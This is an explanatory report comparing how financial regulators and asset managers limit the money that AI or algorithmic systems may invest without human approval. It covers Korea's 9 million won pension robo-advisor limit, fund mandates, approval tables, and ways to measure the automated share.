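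The committee's approval covers the use of the system rather than each trade. A separate provision applies when an AI model takes part in a key decision that affects clients' rights or has a material financial effect. The institution must then have a person review the decision, and must keep the original data and the reasoning path. The guidance sets no figure for what counts as material, so it is unclear whether a €2 million purchase by a €200 million fund would qualify.

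Which uses are high-risk is also somewhat unclear. The list includes transactions in money, asset valuation, credit approval and risk management, and ends with uses that directly affect clients' interests or the conclusion of financial contracts. In the Chinese sentence, "generative AI" can apply to the whole list or only to the last item. The English translation applies it only to the last item. If it applies to the whole list, a conventional scoring model that produces only numbers would not need the committee's approval, although the rule on key decisions would still apply to it.

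The economist Dong Ximiao reads the list broadly. He told Jiang (2026), in *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance*, that institutions need the committee's approval for uses in areas such as fund trading and credit approval, and must report them to the regulator. The guidance limits the reporting duty to generative AI used in services to the public or for high-risk purposes. It consists largely of obligations and instructs supervisors to punish violations severely.

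### Singapore: more autonomy, more controls

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS describes them as supervisory expectations, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can count a breach against a firm when assessing the firm's risks.

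The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks properly, and firms must have a system for identifying and rating those risks. The expectations on human oversight, explainability and testing apply from 7 October 2028, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. A Singapore fund manager therefore has almost two years before the part most relevant to human approval takes effect, though her existing duties to clients still apply.

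A firm has to consider how much autonomy it has given a system when it rates its risk, and the controls should match the rating, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Under the November 2025 draft, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, firms would rate their "reliance" on a system by its autonomy and by the degree of human oversight in the process it supports.

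If the fund's manager stopped approving orders and let the software send them, the system's risk rating would probably rise and the firm would have to do more testing and monitoring, but it could still make the change. Canada's staff describe a point beyond which they don't think a firm can comply, whereas Singapore expects more testing and monitoring as autonomy increases. Singapore's approach is easier to keep up to date because MAS doesn't have to judge what AI can do in any given year. Its weakness is that firms rate their own systems, and a firm that wants to automate has a reason to choose a low-risk rating.

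The Straits Times reports that MAS wants particular attention paid to lending decisions and insurance underwriting, where a biased system could unfairly exclude people. Press accounts of the guidelines give no comparable example about investing. According to Tan, Chia said two days after the guidelines appeared that institutions must be able to ensure that agents act within the user's instructions and the institution's own policies and risk limits.

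MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, it has also worked with firms on SAFR, a framework for controlling what agents do, but has not committed to making it mandatory. A later section describes SAFR and other checks on orders.

### Hong Kong and the EU: advice to clients and judgements about people

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) requires human review in a much narrower area. Its circular of 12 November 2024 covers generative AI language models that licensed firms use in their regulated business. The SFC considers it high-risk to use such a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The circular is not legislation, but the SFC can consider a firm's failure to follow it when judging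 whether the firm is fit to hold a licence.

The SFC's circular addresses the risk that a language model might invent a company's profits and a client might believe it. A person can catch this error by checking the company's accounts. The circular does not apply to the pump-maker purchase if the fund uses a conventional scoring model, which is not a language model and does not advise anyone. The SFC's more recent position on agents is closer to the fund's situation, but it does not require a person to approve every action.

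Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a binding EU rule, a firm that uses an automated or semi-automated system to give advice or manage portfolios keeps full responsibility for assessing suitability. The rule presupposes that software may make the decision to trade. In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA likewise held firms' management bodies responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

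Suitability rules also apply differently to a fund than to an individual client's portfolio. A firm that manages one saver's portfolio has to consider whether shares in the pump maker suit her. If she buys a fund through an adviser instead, the adviser considers whether the fund suits her, but nobody assesses each company in it against her circumstances. The fund's mandate and the rules on diversification and risk management govern its holdings instead. An EU fund manager could therefore let software choose every share without breaching the suitability rules.

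The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses does not include allocating a fund's money. The list does include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A person with a bad credit score may be refused a home loan or a phone contract, possibly because the model discriminates against people like her, whereas a model that scores companies for a fund does not assess individuals.

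The distinction is consistent with the Act's purpose, but it has little to do with the size of the potential loss. The list includes credit models, which might wrongly refuse someone a €5,000 loan if faulty, but not allocation models, which might lose a pension scheme €50 million. China's 2026 guidance, which is from a financial regulator rather than a general law on AI, groups transactions in money with credit approval.

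### The United States: a duty without a list

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes a fiduciary duty on US investment advisers, which means they must act with care and loyalty in the client's best interest. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 guidance that this duty also applies to robo-advisers, which use software to manage portfolios online with little human contact. The duty does not by itself require a person to approve each trade.

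In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that would have covered many uses of AI by advisers and brokers. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in which the technology put their interests ahead of investors', such as when an adviser's model favoured funds that paid the adviser higher fees. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with more than a dozen others.

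The withdrawn proposal would not have required human sign-off, so withdrawing it did not change the rules on sign-off. Under the proposal, a model free of conflicts of interest could have invested a whole fund without approval. The adviser's duty of care remains the main test for the pump-maker purchase. If the sales data were wrong, the SEC or a court could ask whether the adviser had taken reasonable care in choosing and checking the model, but the adviser would not learn whether it had given the software too much freedom until clients had lost money.

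### Who decides, and how much

None of these texts sets a percentage of a fund, or a sum of money, that software may invest without approval. Korea does set an annual amount for one kind of pension money, which the next section covers. The UK is not in the table, but its senior managers' regime also sets no amount.

| Text | Legal force | Who must decide | What software may do | Amount fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
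| Canada, staff notice (2024) | Interprets existing law | A registered person, except within narrow constraints | Research, execution, rebalancing and similar decisions | No |
| China, asset-management opinions (2018) | Below statute, but enforced | A person must step in if herding threatens markets | Invest, once the firm has reported the model's logic | No |
| China, guidance for banks and insurers (2026) | Obligations that supervisors enforce | A person, in high-risk uses that are hard to explain; a committee approves each high-risk use | Other uses, with human review of key decisions | No |
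| Singapore, AI risk guidelines (2026) | Supervisory expectations, in stages from 2027 | Depends on the firm's risk rating | Any use, with controls to match the risk | No |
| Hong Kong, generative AI circular (2024) | Regulator's expectations | A person checks AI advice before clients see it | Uses outside the high-risk category, with fewer checks | No |
| EU, suitability rules | Binding | The firm is responsible, whoever or whatever decides | Advice and portfolio management | No |
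| US, fiduciary duty | Binding | The adviser is responsible | Any use consistent with care and loyalty | No |

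## Korea's limit on pension money managed by algorithms

South Korea lets a person hand over up to 9 million won of her pension savings a year (about $6,500 at mid-2024 exchange rates) to algorithms that invest it without her approving each trade. The limit applies to the individual retirement pension (IRP), an account that holds a worker's retirement pay and any extra savings she adds. The first service opened on 28 March 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Retirement Pension Managed Automatically by Robo-Advisors*. Until then, IRP holders had to give investment instructions themselves, and software could only suggest a portfolio.

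Investment funds don't appear to face a similar limit. In 2019 Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), announced that robo-advisors could manage funds' assets directly if they had appropriate systems and safety measures. The FSC's *Regulatory Reforms to Promote Robo-Advisory Services* (2019) mentions no maximum amount. If the €200 million fund were Korean, its software could probably buy the pump maker's shares without using up any annual allowance.

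### From the testbed to the client's contract

Before an algorithm can manage IRP money, it has to pass a test at Koscom, an IT company owned by the Korea Exchange. Koscom began testing algorithms for retirement pensions in October 2023 and announced the results in June 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI systems to manage retirement funds in Korea*. The test was passed by 206 algorithms: 95 from investment advisory and discretionary firms, 78 from asset managers and 33 from securities firms. It is hard to judge how demanding the test was without knowing how many algorithms failed.

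Koscom reviews the algorithm's operation and the system behind it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Woori Bank Launches Robo-Advisor Discretionary Service for AI-Managed Retirement Pensions*. The testbed's website publishes each algorithm's returns. Koscom approves the algorithm but not its later trades, and some models change after they go into use. The broker Shinhan periodically retrains its model to reflect market conditions, according to 김's *신한투자, 퇴직연금 자동투자 서비스 '신한 SOL 로보 연금' 출시*. A retrained model may behave differently from the version that passed testing.

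The firm also needs the FSC to designate its product an "innovative financial service". This designation exempts the product from particular rules for a limited period so that the firm can try it on real customers. In December 2024 the FSC designated the robo-advisor services of 17 firms.

The client then signs a discretionary contract with one of these firms, usually through the app of the bank or broker that holds her IRP. Hana Bank's amended IRP contract lets the bank pass on the manager's investment choices as it would the client's own. Samsung Securities offers two managers and Korea Investment & Securities offers four (김, 2026, *퇴직연금 500조 시대…AI가 고객자산 굴린다*). The client enters an amount within the limit, and the algorithm handles everything from choosing the investments to trading them.

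Shinhan's algorithm adjusts each portfolio every month, and more often if markets become volatile. The client approves the arrangement once, but doesn't approve individual trades. An employee of the manager may monitor the trading, but the firms describe it as automatic, so this money belongs in the automated share.

### Three years under the limit

A client may entrust up to 9 million won a year to an algorithm and can carry any unused part of that limit forward. For example, a client who signs a contract in 2025, entrusts 6 million won that year and adds nothing in 2026 would stay within the limit if she added 15 million won in 2027.

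| Year | New allowance | Carried in | Available | Entrusted that year | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 million | 0 | 9 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| 2026 | 9 million | 3 million | 12 million | 0 | 12 million |
| 2027 | 9 million | 12 million | 21 million | 15 million | 6 million |

The annual limit of 9 million won accumulates, so in 2027 she can entrust far more than that at once. After three years she may have entrusted up to 27 million won in total, however she spread it. If she skips a year, she can use that year's allowance later and loses only the time the money might have been invested.

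It is less clear whether the years before a client's first contract count toward the limit. ZDNet Korea's *퇴직연금, AI·알고리즘이 관리한다* reported in 2025 that someone who didn't sign up that year would have 18 million won available in 2026. Shinhan counts contract years from the date of the client's first application, so a newcomer might start with 9 million won whenever she joins.

The FSC states the limit per IRP account, but the amounts that several robo-advisors manage for one client count together, so hiring a second one doesn't raise the limit. A client can manage part of an account herself and entrust the rest to a robo-advisor.

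The limit appears to apply to what the client contributes, not to what the investments are later worth. If 9 million won grew to 12 million, the client would presumably not have to withdraw the extra 3 million. It is less clear whether the limit covers employers' contributions. The Asia Business Daily's *Hana Bank Launches Financial Sector's First Retirement Pension 'Robo-Advisor Discretionary Management Service'* reports that clients can entrust up to 9 million won a year of their own contributions and can also agree to entrust "user contributions", which is probably a literal translation of the Korean term for employers' contributions. If these don't count toward the limit, a client with a large sum of retirement pay could entrust far more than 9 million won a year.

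### Advice on the whole account

Korean firms also sell a version in which the algorithm only gives advice, which the annual limit doesn't cover. December & Company, which runs the robo-advisor Fint, offers both versions. Its discretionary service must stay within the 9 million won limit, while its advice can cover the client's entire IRP, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pint Launches Retirement Pension IRP Advisory Service*.

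The largest advisory service with available figures is run by the broker Mirae Asset Securities. It had 145,302 accounts worth 8.9 trillion won on 5 October 2026, according to 서울신문's *방치된 퇴직연금, 로보어드바이저로 ‘스마트 관리’… 8조 돌파* (2026). The algorithm proposes a portfolio, and the client sends the instruction to invest by approving it. When the algorithm later recommends a change, the client receives a message with a link and can accept in a few clicks. If the client ignores the message, the portfolio should stay as it is.

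The human in this human-in-the-loop system is the client, who has no data team to question about a recommendation. The service has become popular with workers who are too busy to manage their pensions or have little investing experience, and many of them probably accept whatever the message recommends. The algorithm may then have almost as much influence over a 60 million won account as it would with full discretion, but no annual limit applies because the client approved the recommendation.

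The distinction still gives the client some protection, because she can refuse each change before it happens. But the Korean rule depends on who has the formal power to decide, not on how carefully that person uses it.

### What 9 million won leaves out

The limit applies to each client, so it doesn't restrict the total that a firm's algorithms manage. A firm with 100,000 clients could take in 900 billion won in a year without any client exceeding the limit. Its algorithms could trade all of that money without human approval, giving the firm an automated share of 100%.

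The limit also does not fix the share of a client's savings that an algorithm may manage. Someone with 9 million won in her IRP can entrust all of it in the first year, while someone with 90 million can entrust a tenth. This restricts people with large accounts the most, though they could perhaps better afford the losses from a mistake. The limit counts money going in, and a later section compares this approach with measures based on holdings or risk.

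The limit does protect individual clients. As long as the account can't borrow, a client who has entrusted 9 million won can lose only that money and any gains on it, whatever the algorithm buys. But the same fault could affect every account that uses the algorithm. If those 100,000 clients lost 20% of their money, each would lose 1.8 million won, or 180 billion won in total. Their accounts would also be selling at the same time, which is the herding that worries China's regulators.

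Under a separate rule, an IRP may in principle hold no more than 70% of its money in risky assets, whether a person or an algorithm chooses them. Korea does not set a percentage limit on how much of the account an algorithm may manage.

### Why the figure is 9 million

Korean savers already knew the figure of 9 million won from the tax credit on pension saving. In 2023 the government raised the amount of yearly saving that qualifies for the credit from 7 million to 9 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increased Tax Credits for IRP... Bond Investments Also Possible in ISA*. Savers could pay in up to 18 million won a year, but only the first 9 million earned the credit. The ceiling was still 9 million in November 2026, when *IRP, 세액공제 한도 900만원까지만 납입?* (서, 2026) described a worker who had paid in exactly that amount every year.

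The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. That worker could let an algorithm manage every won she paid in, so the limit would restrict only the money she had built up earlier.

The FSC's reported reasons for the exemption were better returns, reasonable costs and convenience. It wanted to draw savings out of products that guarantee the original sum and usually earn little. The reports of its announcement include no risk-based reason for 9 million won, such as an estimate of how much a household could afford to lose to a faulty model. The FSC may have had such a reason and not published it. But if the figure follows the tax ceiling, a change to the tax credit could alter the case for the limit even if there were no new evidence about algorithms.

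A gradually rising limit could also serve as a trial, with clients entrusting more as evidence builds up. The carry-over makes the limit less useful as a trial, because the allowance grows with time regardless of an algorithm's record. In 2027, the client in the example could give 21 million won to an algorithm that had just started trading.

### Small accounts and one very good year

Mirae Asset Global Investments, an asset manager in the same group as the broker, launched its discretionary service M-ROBO in April 2025. A year later the service had 5,341 accounts holding about 16.3 billion won, according to 아시아경제's *미래에셋운용 'M-ROBO', 출시 1년만에 운용자산 160억 돌파*. The average account held about 3 million won, or a third of one year's allowance. The average account in the broker's advisory service held about 61 million won, 20 times as much.

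The limit must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if all 145,302 advisory accounts were IRPs and switched to discretionary management, their owners could entrust at most 1.3 trillion won in the first year, about 15% of the 8.9 trillion. But the advisory service has also been running since 2022 and is free to the broker's pension customers. And M-ROBO's average client had used so little of the allowance that a higher limit would probably have made no difference.

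Figures for robo-advisors outside pensions also suggest that Koreans try them with small sums even when they are free to invest more. At the end of 2025, 374,853 people had discretionary robo-advisor contracts of all kinds, worth 1.17 trillion won in total, or about 3.1 million won per person, according to Koscom data in 헤럴드경제's *“사람보다 낫다?” 로보어드바이저 고수익률에 직장인 돈 몰린다*. Most of these contracts probably had nothing to do with the new pension service or its limit, because the number of clients had grown by only about 49,000 that year.

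These contracts returned 14.89% on average. One of NH Investment & Securities' pension algorithms made 60.39% in a year, against a market average of 22.4%, and the brokers have advertised results like this. All retirement pensions together earned a provisional 6.47% in 2025, according to the Labour Ministry, but 75.4% of that money was in products that guarantee the original sum (박, 2026, *500조 퇴직연금 시장 노리는 RA 핀테크…AI 연금운용 경쟁 본격화*). People who held shares instead probably did better, with or without an algorithm, while the Korean stock index was setting records. The top algorithm's return in one year is also a poor guide to its return in the next, and none of these results shows how the pension algorithms would perform in a long fall in prices.

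### The limit and the exemption in 2026

The limit stayed the same when more large brokers joined. Mirae Asset Securities added a discretionary service with an annual limit of 9 million won on 5 August 2026, according to 이 in *미래에셋증권, 퇴직연금 로보Wrap 출시…AI가 자산배분·매매 맡는다*. Shinhan's service, which opened on 31 August, has the same limit.

The government is more interested in widening the exemption. 서울신문's *정부, 수익률 낮은 퇴직연금 상품 퇴출 추진* (2026) reports that the Labour Ministry told parliament in March that it would analyse the pilot's results and then consider making the pilot permanent. In October the financial authorities were considering an extension to defined-contribution pensions, in which employers pay in and workers choose the investments. 이데일리's *퇴직연금 로보어드바이저, DC형까지 확대…329조 시장 열린다* (2026) reports that they were doing so because robo-advisors in IRPs had earned more than the target-date funds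 in those pensions, which move from shares into safer assets as retirement approaches. Higher returns are a reason to offer the service to more people, but they don't determine how much each person should be allowed to entrust to it.

Two days later the government published a wider pension reform. It plans to relax the 70% limit on risky assets in IRPs in stages, according to 양, in *기금형에 사외적립까지 커지는 퇴직연금 시장, 증권가 "DC 규제는 과제*. The reported measures don't change the 9 million won limit. If that limit stays and the 70% limit is relaxed, an algorithm will be able to take more risk with the same amount of money.

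The exemption may be about to expire. In April 2026 the FSC gave a two-year extension to an unrelated service that it had designated in April 2024, according to 채 in *금융위, 한국투자증권 'MMW-CMA 간편 가입서비스' 등 13건 혁신금융서비스 지정*. If the robo-advisor designations of December 2024 also lasted two years, they expire in December 2026. The FSC does not appear to have announced a renewal by the start of that month, but two large brokers launched services in August, so they probably did not expect to have to close them in December.

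## What fund mandates and asset managers permit

Korea's regulator set the 9 million won limit for savers, but in most other markets clients and asset managers have to decide how much money software may invest without approval.

Suppose a pension scheme owns the whole €200 million fund and wants a person to approve everything beyond the first 10% of NAV. Who can enforce that limit depends on whether it appears in the management agreement, the fund's prospectus, the manager's answers to a questionnaire, the board's statement of risk appetite or the firm's internal approval table.

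### From the client's contract to the firm's approval table

An investment management agreement is the contract between a client and a manager, so the client can enforce it directly. These agreements often set limits as percentages. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, may hold at most 2% of its value in renewable-energy infrastructure. Norges Bank (2026), the central bank that manages the fund, reported that the fund had reached 0.4% and was on course for 1% by 2030.

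The pension scheme's clause could be just as short: "The Manager shall invest no more than 10% of NAV without a named portfolio manager's prior approval." If the software invested 12% without that approval, the manager would be in breach, and the scheme could claim compensation or perhaps end the contract.

Clients might find it harder to win compensation for this breach than for the purchase of a forbidden investment, where they can point to the loss on that investment. The extra €4 million invested without approval could be in ordinary companies that the mandate allows. If those holdings lost half their value, the manager could argue that a person would have approved the same purchases and the client would have lost the €2 million anyway. A careful client would have the contract state who pays for losses on unapproved trades.

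Management agreements are usually confidential, so it is hard to know whether any contain such a clause. None of the managers described in this section appears to publish a percentage.

Public funds set out their terms in a prospectus, and investors can't negotiate them. The prospectus attached to FINQ's *Supplement to the Summary Prospectuses* (2026) covers two US exchange-traded funds that use an AI model, which "operates fully autonomously, without human intervention or interference". The model ranks the companies in the S&P 500 every day. One of the funds, AIUP, holds roughly the top 14 to 20, in proportions the model also sets. FINQ, the firm behind the model, promises that it "will not intervene or override" these choices except to comply with regulations.

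This clause restricts people instead of software. If the pump maker were in the index and ranked highly because a data feed had counted its sales twice, FINQ could probably correct the feed, since it is allowed to fix malfunctions. But if one of its portfolio managers merely thought the shares were too expensive, she would have to let the purchase go ahead. The prospectus still names people with primary responsibility for the fund's day-to-day management, even though they have promised not to choose its holdings.

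Nearly all of AIUP's capital therefore counts toward the automated share, but the fund held only about $5 million in September 2026, according to ETF Central's *FINQ FIRST U.S. Large Cap AI-Managed Equity ETF* (2026). The fund must normally keep at least 80% of its net assets in large US companies, which restricts what the model may buy but not how much it may buy without approval.

The SEC can act against a fund with a misleading prospectus, and investors can sue. A firm that secretly overrode its model after making FINQ's promise could face the same kind of claim as one that secretly let software run a fund it had advertised as managed by people.

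Large investors also send managers a due-diligence questionnaire before they invest. The Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body for hedge funds and similar managers, surveyed 18 investors for its 2025 report *Charting the course*. Of these, 29%, or about five, included specific questions on generative AI, and another 29% expected to add some that year. One endowment asks for a copy of the manager's AI policies, examples of how its teams use AI, and an account of how they review the models' output.

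These questions tend to be about data and oversight more than amounts of money. Cambridge Associates, an investment consultant, now checks whether a manager's AI policies and controls protect confidential information (*Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance*, 2026). AIMA's standard questionnaire has had a module on models and systematic trading since at least 2019. A new edition added more than 100 questions, and AIMA's (2025) list of key changes included technology risks but did not mention AI.

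An investor could add the question "What percentage of our money would your software invest without a named person's approval?" The answer isn't normally a contractual promise. If the manager answers 10% and later moves to 40%, the investor may only be able to withdraw its money, unless the original answer was false or the manager had agreed to report changes. An investor that wants to enforce the 10% should have it written into the management agreement or a side letter (a separate agreement with one investor).

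The last two documents are internal. A board's risk appetite statement sets out how much of each kind of risk the board will accept, and it could include a 10% share cap. The board enforces it by demanding an explanation, cutting the software's budget or replacing the executive in charge. Clients usually can't sue over a breach because they aren't party to the document, but a regulator could use it as evidence. A UK senior manager who ignored her board's limit would struggle to show that she took reasonable steps.

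A delegated-authority table turns the board's general limit into instructions for particular orders. The €200 million fund's table might combine the approval threshold, share cap and pre-trade limit from the earlier example:

| Size of order | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 million | The software, until its unapproved investments reach €20 million |
| Over €1 million and up to €3 million | The portfolio manager |
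| Over €3 million and up to €5 million | The head of investments |
| Over €5 million | Nobody, unless the investment committee first raises the pre-trade limit |

The €2 million order for the pump maker's shares needs the portfolio manager's approval. If a trader places it without her approval, the firm can discipline him, but the purchase will usually stand because the seller had no reason to know about the table. The firm may then have to sell the shares and cover any loss itself. The first row of the table also needs to name a person who is responsible for what the software buys.

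### What managers do in practice

Man Group, a hedge fund manager listed in London, has people approve trading strategies that its AI system AlphaGPT invents. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, portfolio manager Ziang Fang says AlphaGPT must first state a hypothesis and an economic reason for it. It then writes the code and runs a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. It can't reverse its hypothesis after seeing the results. For example, if it predicted that companies with growing inventories of unsold goods would do badly and the test showed them doing well, it couldn't simply start buying their shares.

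People review every step, and developers read the code line by line. A signal (a rule for predicting prices) that meets the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading, where the firm compares its results with the research. In *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, a podcast interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, technology chief Gary Collier said that 15 or 20 models originated by AI had passed the committee by July 2026. A year earlier, Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reported several dozen approved signals. One model can combine several signals, which may explain the difference.

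The committee has the final say on a strategy, but neither Fang nor Collier describes anyone approving individual trades. Collier insists that the firm must always be able to explain why a trade happened. That requires a good record of the model's reasons, but not a person's approval beforehand.

Man Group's systematic business, which invests mainly by model, manages $156 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *AI and talent war big factors in Man Group's quant revamp*. The whole group manages $228.7 billion, according to *AI from the Asset Manager's Perspective*, a speaker's biography published by the Californian pension fund CalPERS. If nobody approves the systematic trades, about two-thirds of the group's money counts as automated. AlphaGPT's strategies may account for very little of that, since Man Group ran systematic funds long before it built AlphaGPT. The firm does not appear to publish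 how much those strategies trade or any limit on the amount.

Fortune (2024) reported that Bridgewater, a US hedge fund manager, tested its machine-learning strategy with about $100 million of its main fund, Pure Alpha, before launching a separate fund with about $2 billion. Such a small trial works much like a share cap because it limits how much money depends on the new system. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater* (2026) reported that the strategy had passed $5 billion by March 2026.

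It is less clear who approves the strategy's trades. Bridgewater's *Risks associated with use of AI Tools*, an undated disclosure to investors, states that the firm will use AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" after determining that this use and its oversight are consistent with the firm's obligations. But the Financial Times report mentioned earlier included Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades on its own.

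Both accounts could be accurate if a person checks the system's decisions before it trades, or if the newspaper meant newer AI agents. At the fund's launch, The Wealth Advisor reported that people would control risk management and could use a manual kill switch. Being able to stop the system doesn't mean anyone approves its trades, so the fund could be either in-the-loop or on-the-loop. Bridgewater does not appear to have published a limit on how much the strategy may invest without sign-off.

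Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, leaves investment decisions to people. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026) reports one exception, the use of AI to analyse when to trade, which reduces the fund's transaction costs. Chief executive Nicolai Tangen said a long-term investor was under less pressure to automate than a high-frequency trader.

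The fund's head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, said that AI agents would eventually make some limited decisions while staff "just monitor" them. Oversight of those decisions would then move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. Officials are holding back for now because the tools still make mistakes.

A "limited" decision could still be very large at this fund. 0.1% of the fund is $2.1 billion, and the 2% it may put into renewable-energy infrastructure is about $42 billion. The fund does not appear to have published a similar percentage limit for investments chosen by AI. Such a limit would be harder to apply, because the fund would need records of which investments software chose, whereas a wind farm is easy to identify.

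Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, have less scope to remove people from the process. Software can score a start-up, but the fund still has to agree a price with the founders, and someone with authority has to sign the contract. In 2014 the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that software called VITAL would vote on its investments alongside the human members of its board. With only one vote among several, VITAL couldn't commit money without human approval. A fund that promised to put €500,000 into every start-up that its software scored above 80 would be more automated, even if a partner signed every contract. The amount it could invest this way would depend on how many start-ups scored above 80, unless the fund also set a cap.

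H2O Asset Management stopped its system from suggesting trades because portfolio managers deferred too heavily to the suggestions, its technology chief told Thompson of Hedgeweek. The system now helps managers ask better questions. If H2O had kept the suggestions and relied on managers to sign off on them, its records might have shown a person approving every trade while the software effectively made the decisions.

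### Approving a strategy instead of its trades

Systematic managers object that approving each trade would destroy their method. alphaAI Capital's *Does AI Replace Human Judgment in Investing?* says that institutional systematic strategies do not work through manual approval before execution. People at the firm design the strategy, set its risk limits and can intervene, but the trades follow automatically. alphaAI sells such strategies and so has an interest in defending them, but its account is close to Man Group's description of its own process.

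The objection is strongest when the trades depend on one another. Suppose the model proposes buying €2 million of the pump maker's shares and selling €2 million of a rival's, because it predicts that the pump maker will do better. If both trades go through, the fund's total investment in industrial companies stays the same. If a reviewer approves the purchase but refuses the sale, the fund ends up with €2 million more in the industry, although neither the proposal nor her refusal was meant to increase it.

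Selective approval also makes the backtest less useful. A backtest on ten years of trades shows what would have happened if the firm had followed every signal. If a person rejects one order in ten because it makes her uneasy, the fund is no longer using the strategy the committee tested. Her rejections might improve the results or make them worse, which a later section considers.

A common reply is that people still approve the investments, but earlier. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post giving its author's own opinion, argues that the important decision is now the design of the system rather than the individual trade. It says committees should approve the system's risk limits and its rules for involving a person as formally as they approve an investment policy. It also says that no team should be able to increase the system's autonomy by itself, and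 that the committee should regularly check how often the system operates close to its limits.

This reply is fairly convincing if the approval includes a budget. "We approve the model" leaves the amount open, whereas "We approve the model for up to €20 million until 30 June, with no more than €1 million in any company" gives the firm limits to enforce and a date to review the decision. Without an end date, an approval can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. Bridgewater's strategy grew from $100 million to a reported $5 billion in little more than two years, and a committee comfortable with $100 million would have had good reason to reconsider long before the strategy reached $5 billion.

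Even with a budget, a committee can't foresee later faults. When it accepted the scoring model last spring, it could not have known that a data feed would count the pump maker's sales twice in the autumn.

Some quantitative managers see human sign-off as an advantage. The Dutch asset manager Robeco (2026) suggests that access to AI models won't by itself improve returns, and that the difference may come from the workflow around them, including mandate boundaries and human sign-off. This is marketing material, and it doesn't specify whether people would sign off on strategies or trades.

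A mandate has to specify what counts as human approval. If software makes all of a fund's trades, the fund's automated share is zero when approving the strategy counts, and 100% when only approving individual trades does. Under the first definition, a manager could comply with a contract that says "10% without human approval" by having a committee approve the strategy at a single meeting. It would be clearer to count the trades as automated and treat the strategy's budget as the cap on them.

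### What industry bodies recommend

AIMA's advice comes closest to requiring human sign-off. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, an article by the US law firm Venable, AIMA's 2025 guide recommends human-in-the-loop controls so that a person reviews final investment decisions. If every trade counts as a final investment decision, most systematic funds would not meet this standard, because they make many trades a day without human review.

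AIMA probably didn't intend that. *Charting the course*, which is about generative AI, asks managers to "maintain human oversight for execution and key decisions", and oversight can mean watching a system without approving what it does. Of the 150 managers AIMA surveyed for the paper, only 3% used generative AI for portfolio optimisation. Managers of trend-following and similar futures funds, which rely heavily on models, were among the least likely to use generative AI in their investment teams. Advice about generative AI may therefore have little effect on the firms that already trade the most money automatically.

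The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members take part in wholesale markets, assumes that much trading is already automatic. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) does not ask for a person to approve each trade, but it calls for two people to answer for each market-making agent: one who owns the code and one who oversees how the business uses it and the risks involved. The FMSB also wants limits on prices, order sizes and positions to work independently of the AI. As models become harder to explain, it wants firms to concentrate on monitoring their outputs.

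A systematic manager could follow the FMSB's advice without changing how it invests, so the advice is practical but undemanding. It would satisfy a client who mainly wants to prevent a €20 million typing error, but it would do less for the pension scheme that wants someone to consider whether the fund should own the pump maker.

The first AI standards for fund managers from China's fund association focus on data and security. They require audit trails and access controls, and they forbid firms to feed core trading instructions directly into the training of AI models, according to Liang (2026), in *China Issues First AI Standards for Fund Managers*. Liang doesn't mention any limit on the share of capital AI may invest or any requirement for human approval. Nine large fund managers helped write the standards, along with technology suppliers such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

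The FMSB's publication reviews current practice and sets no standards. The FMSB's working group plans to develop guidance on model risk and trading controls for AI, which could give clients more specific wording to copy into a contract.

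## Defining and calculating the capped share

A pension scheme and its manager could disagree about whether the fund has broken a clause that lets software invest at most 10% of NAV without a portfolio manager's prior approval. They need to agree on what they are measuring, which approvals count, and how to treat borrowed money, offsetting positions and investments in other funds. Korea avoids most of these questions by counting only what each saver pays in.

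### Holdings, flow and risk

The most obvious way to measure the automated share is by what the fund owns on a given day:

> Share by holdings = value of positions taken without sign-off ÷ NAV

Flow measures trading over a period, whether or not the fund still owns what it bought:

> Share by flow = value of trades made without sign-off ÷ value of all trades in the period

Suppose a $1 billion fund lets software run $100 million, while people approve every trade in the other $900 million. The software replaces its whole portfolio 50 times a year and the people replace theirs once. The automated share is 10% by holdings but about 85% by flow, because the software makes $5 billion of the fund's $5.9 billion in annual purchases.

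If everything the software owned became worthless tomorrow, the fund would lose 10% of its value, however often the software had traded. But each trade adds costs and another chance for error. If replacing the portfolio costs 0.1% of its value, doing so 50 times a year costs $5 million, and a cap on holdings would not account for that expense.

Measuring the share by holdings also leaves out some decisions. If software sells $50 million of shares that a person chose and leaves the money in cash, the sale adds nothing to the software's share. Measuring by flow includes the sale, but the result depends heavily on the period. If people do all their trading in January and the software also trades in February, the software's share of February's trades is 100%.

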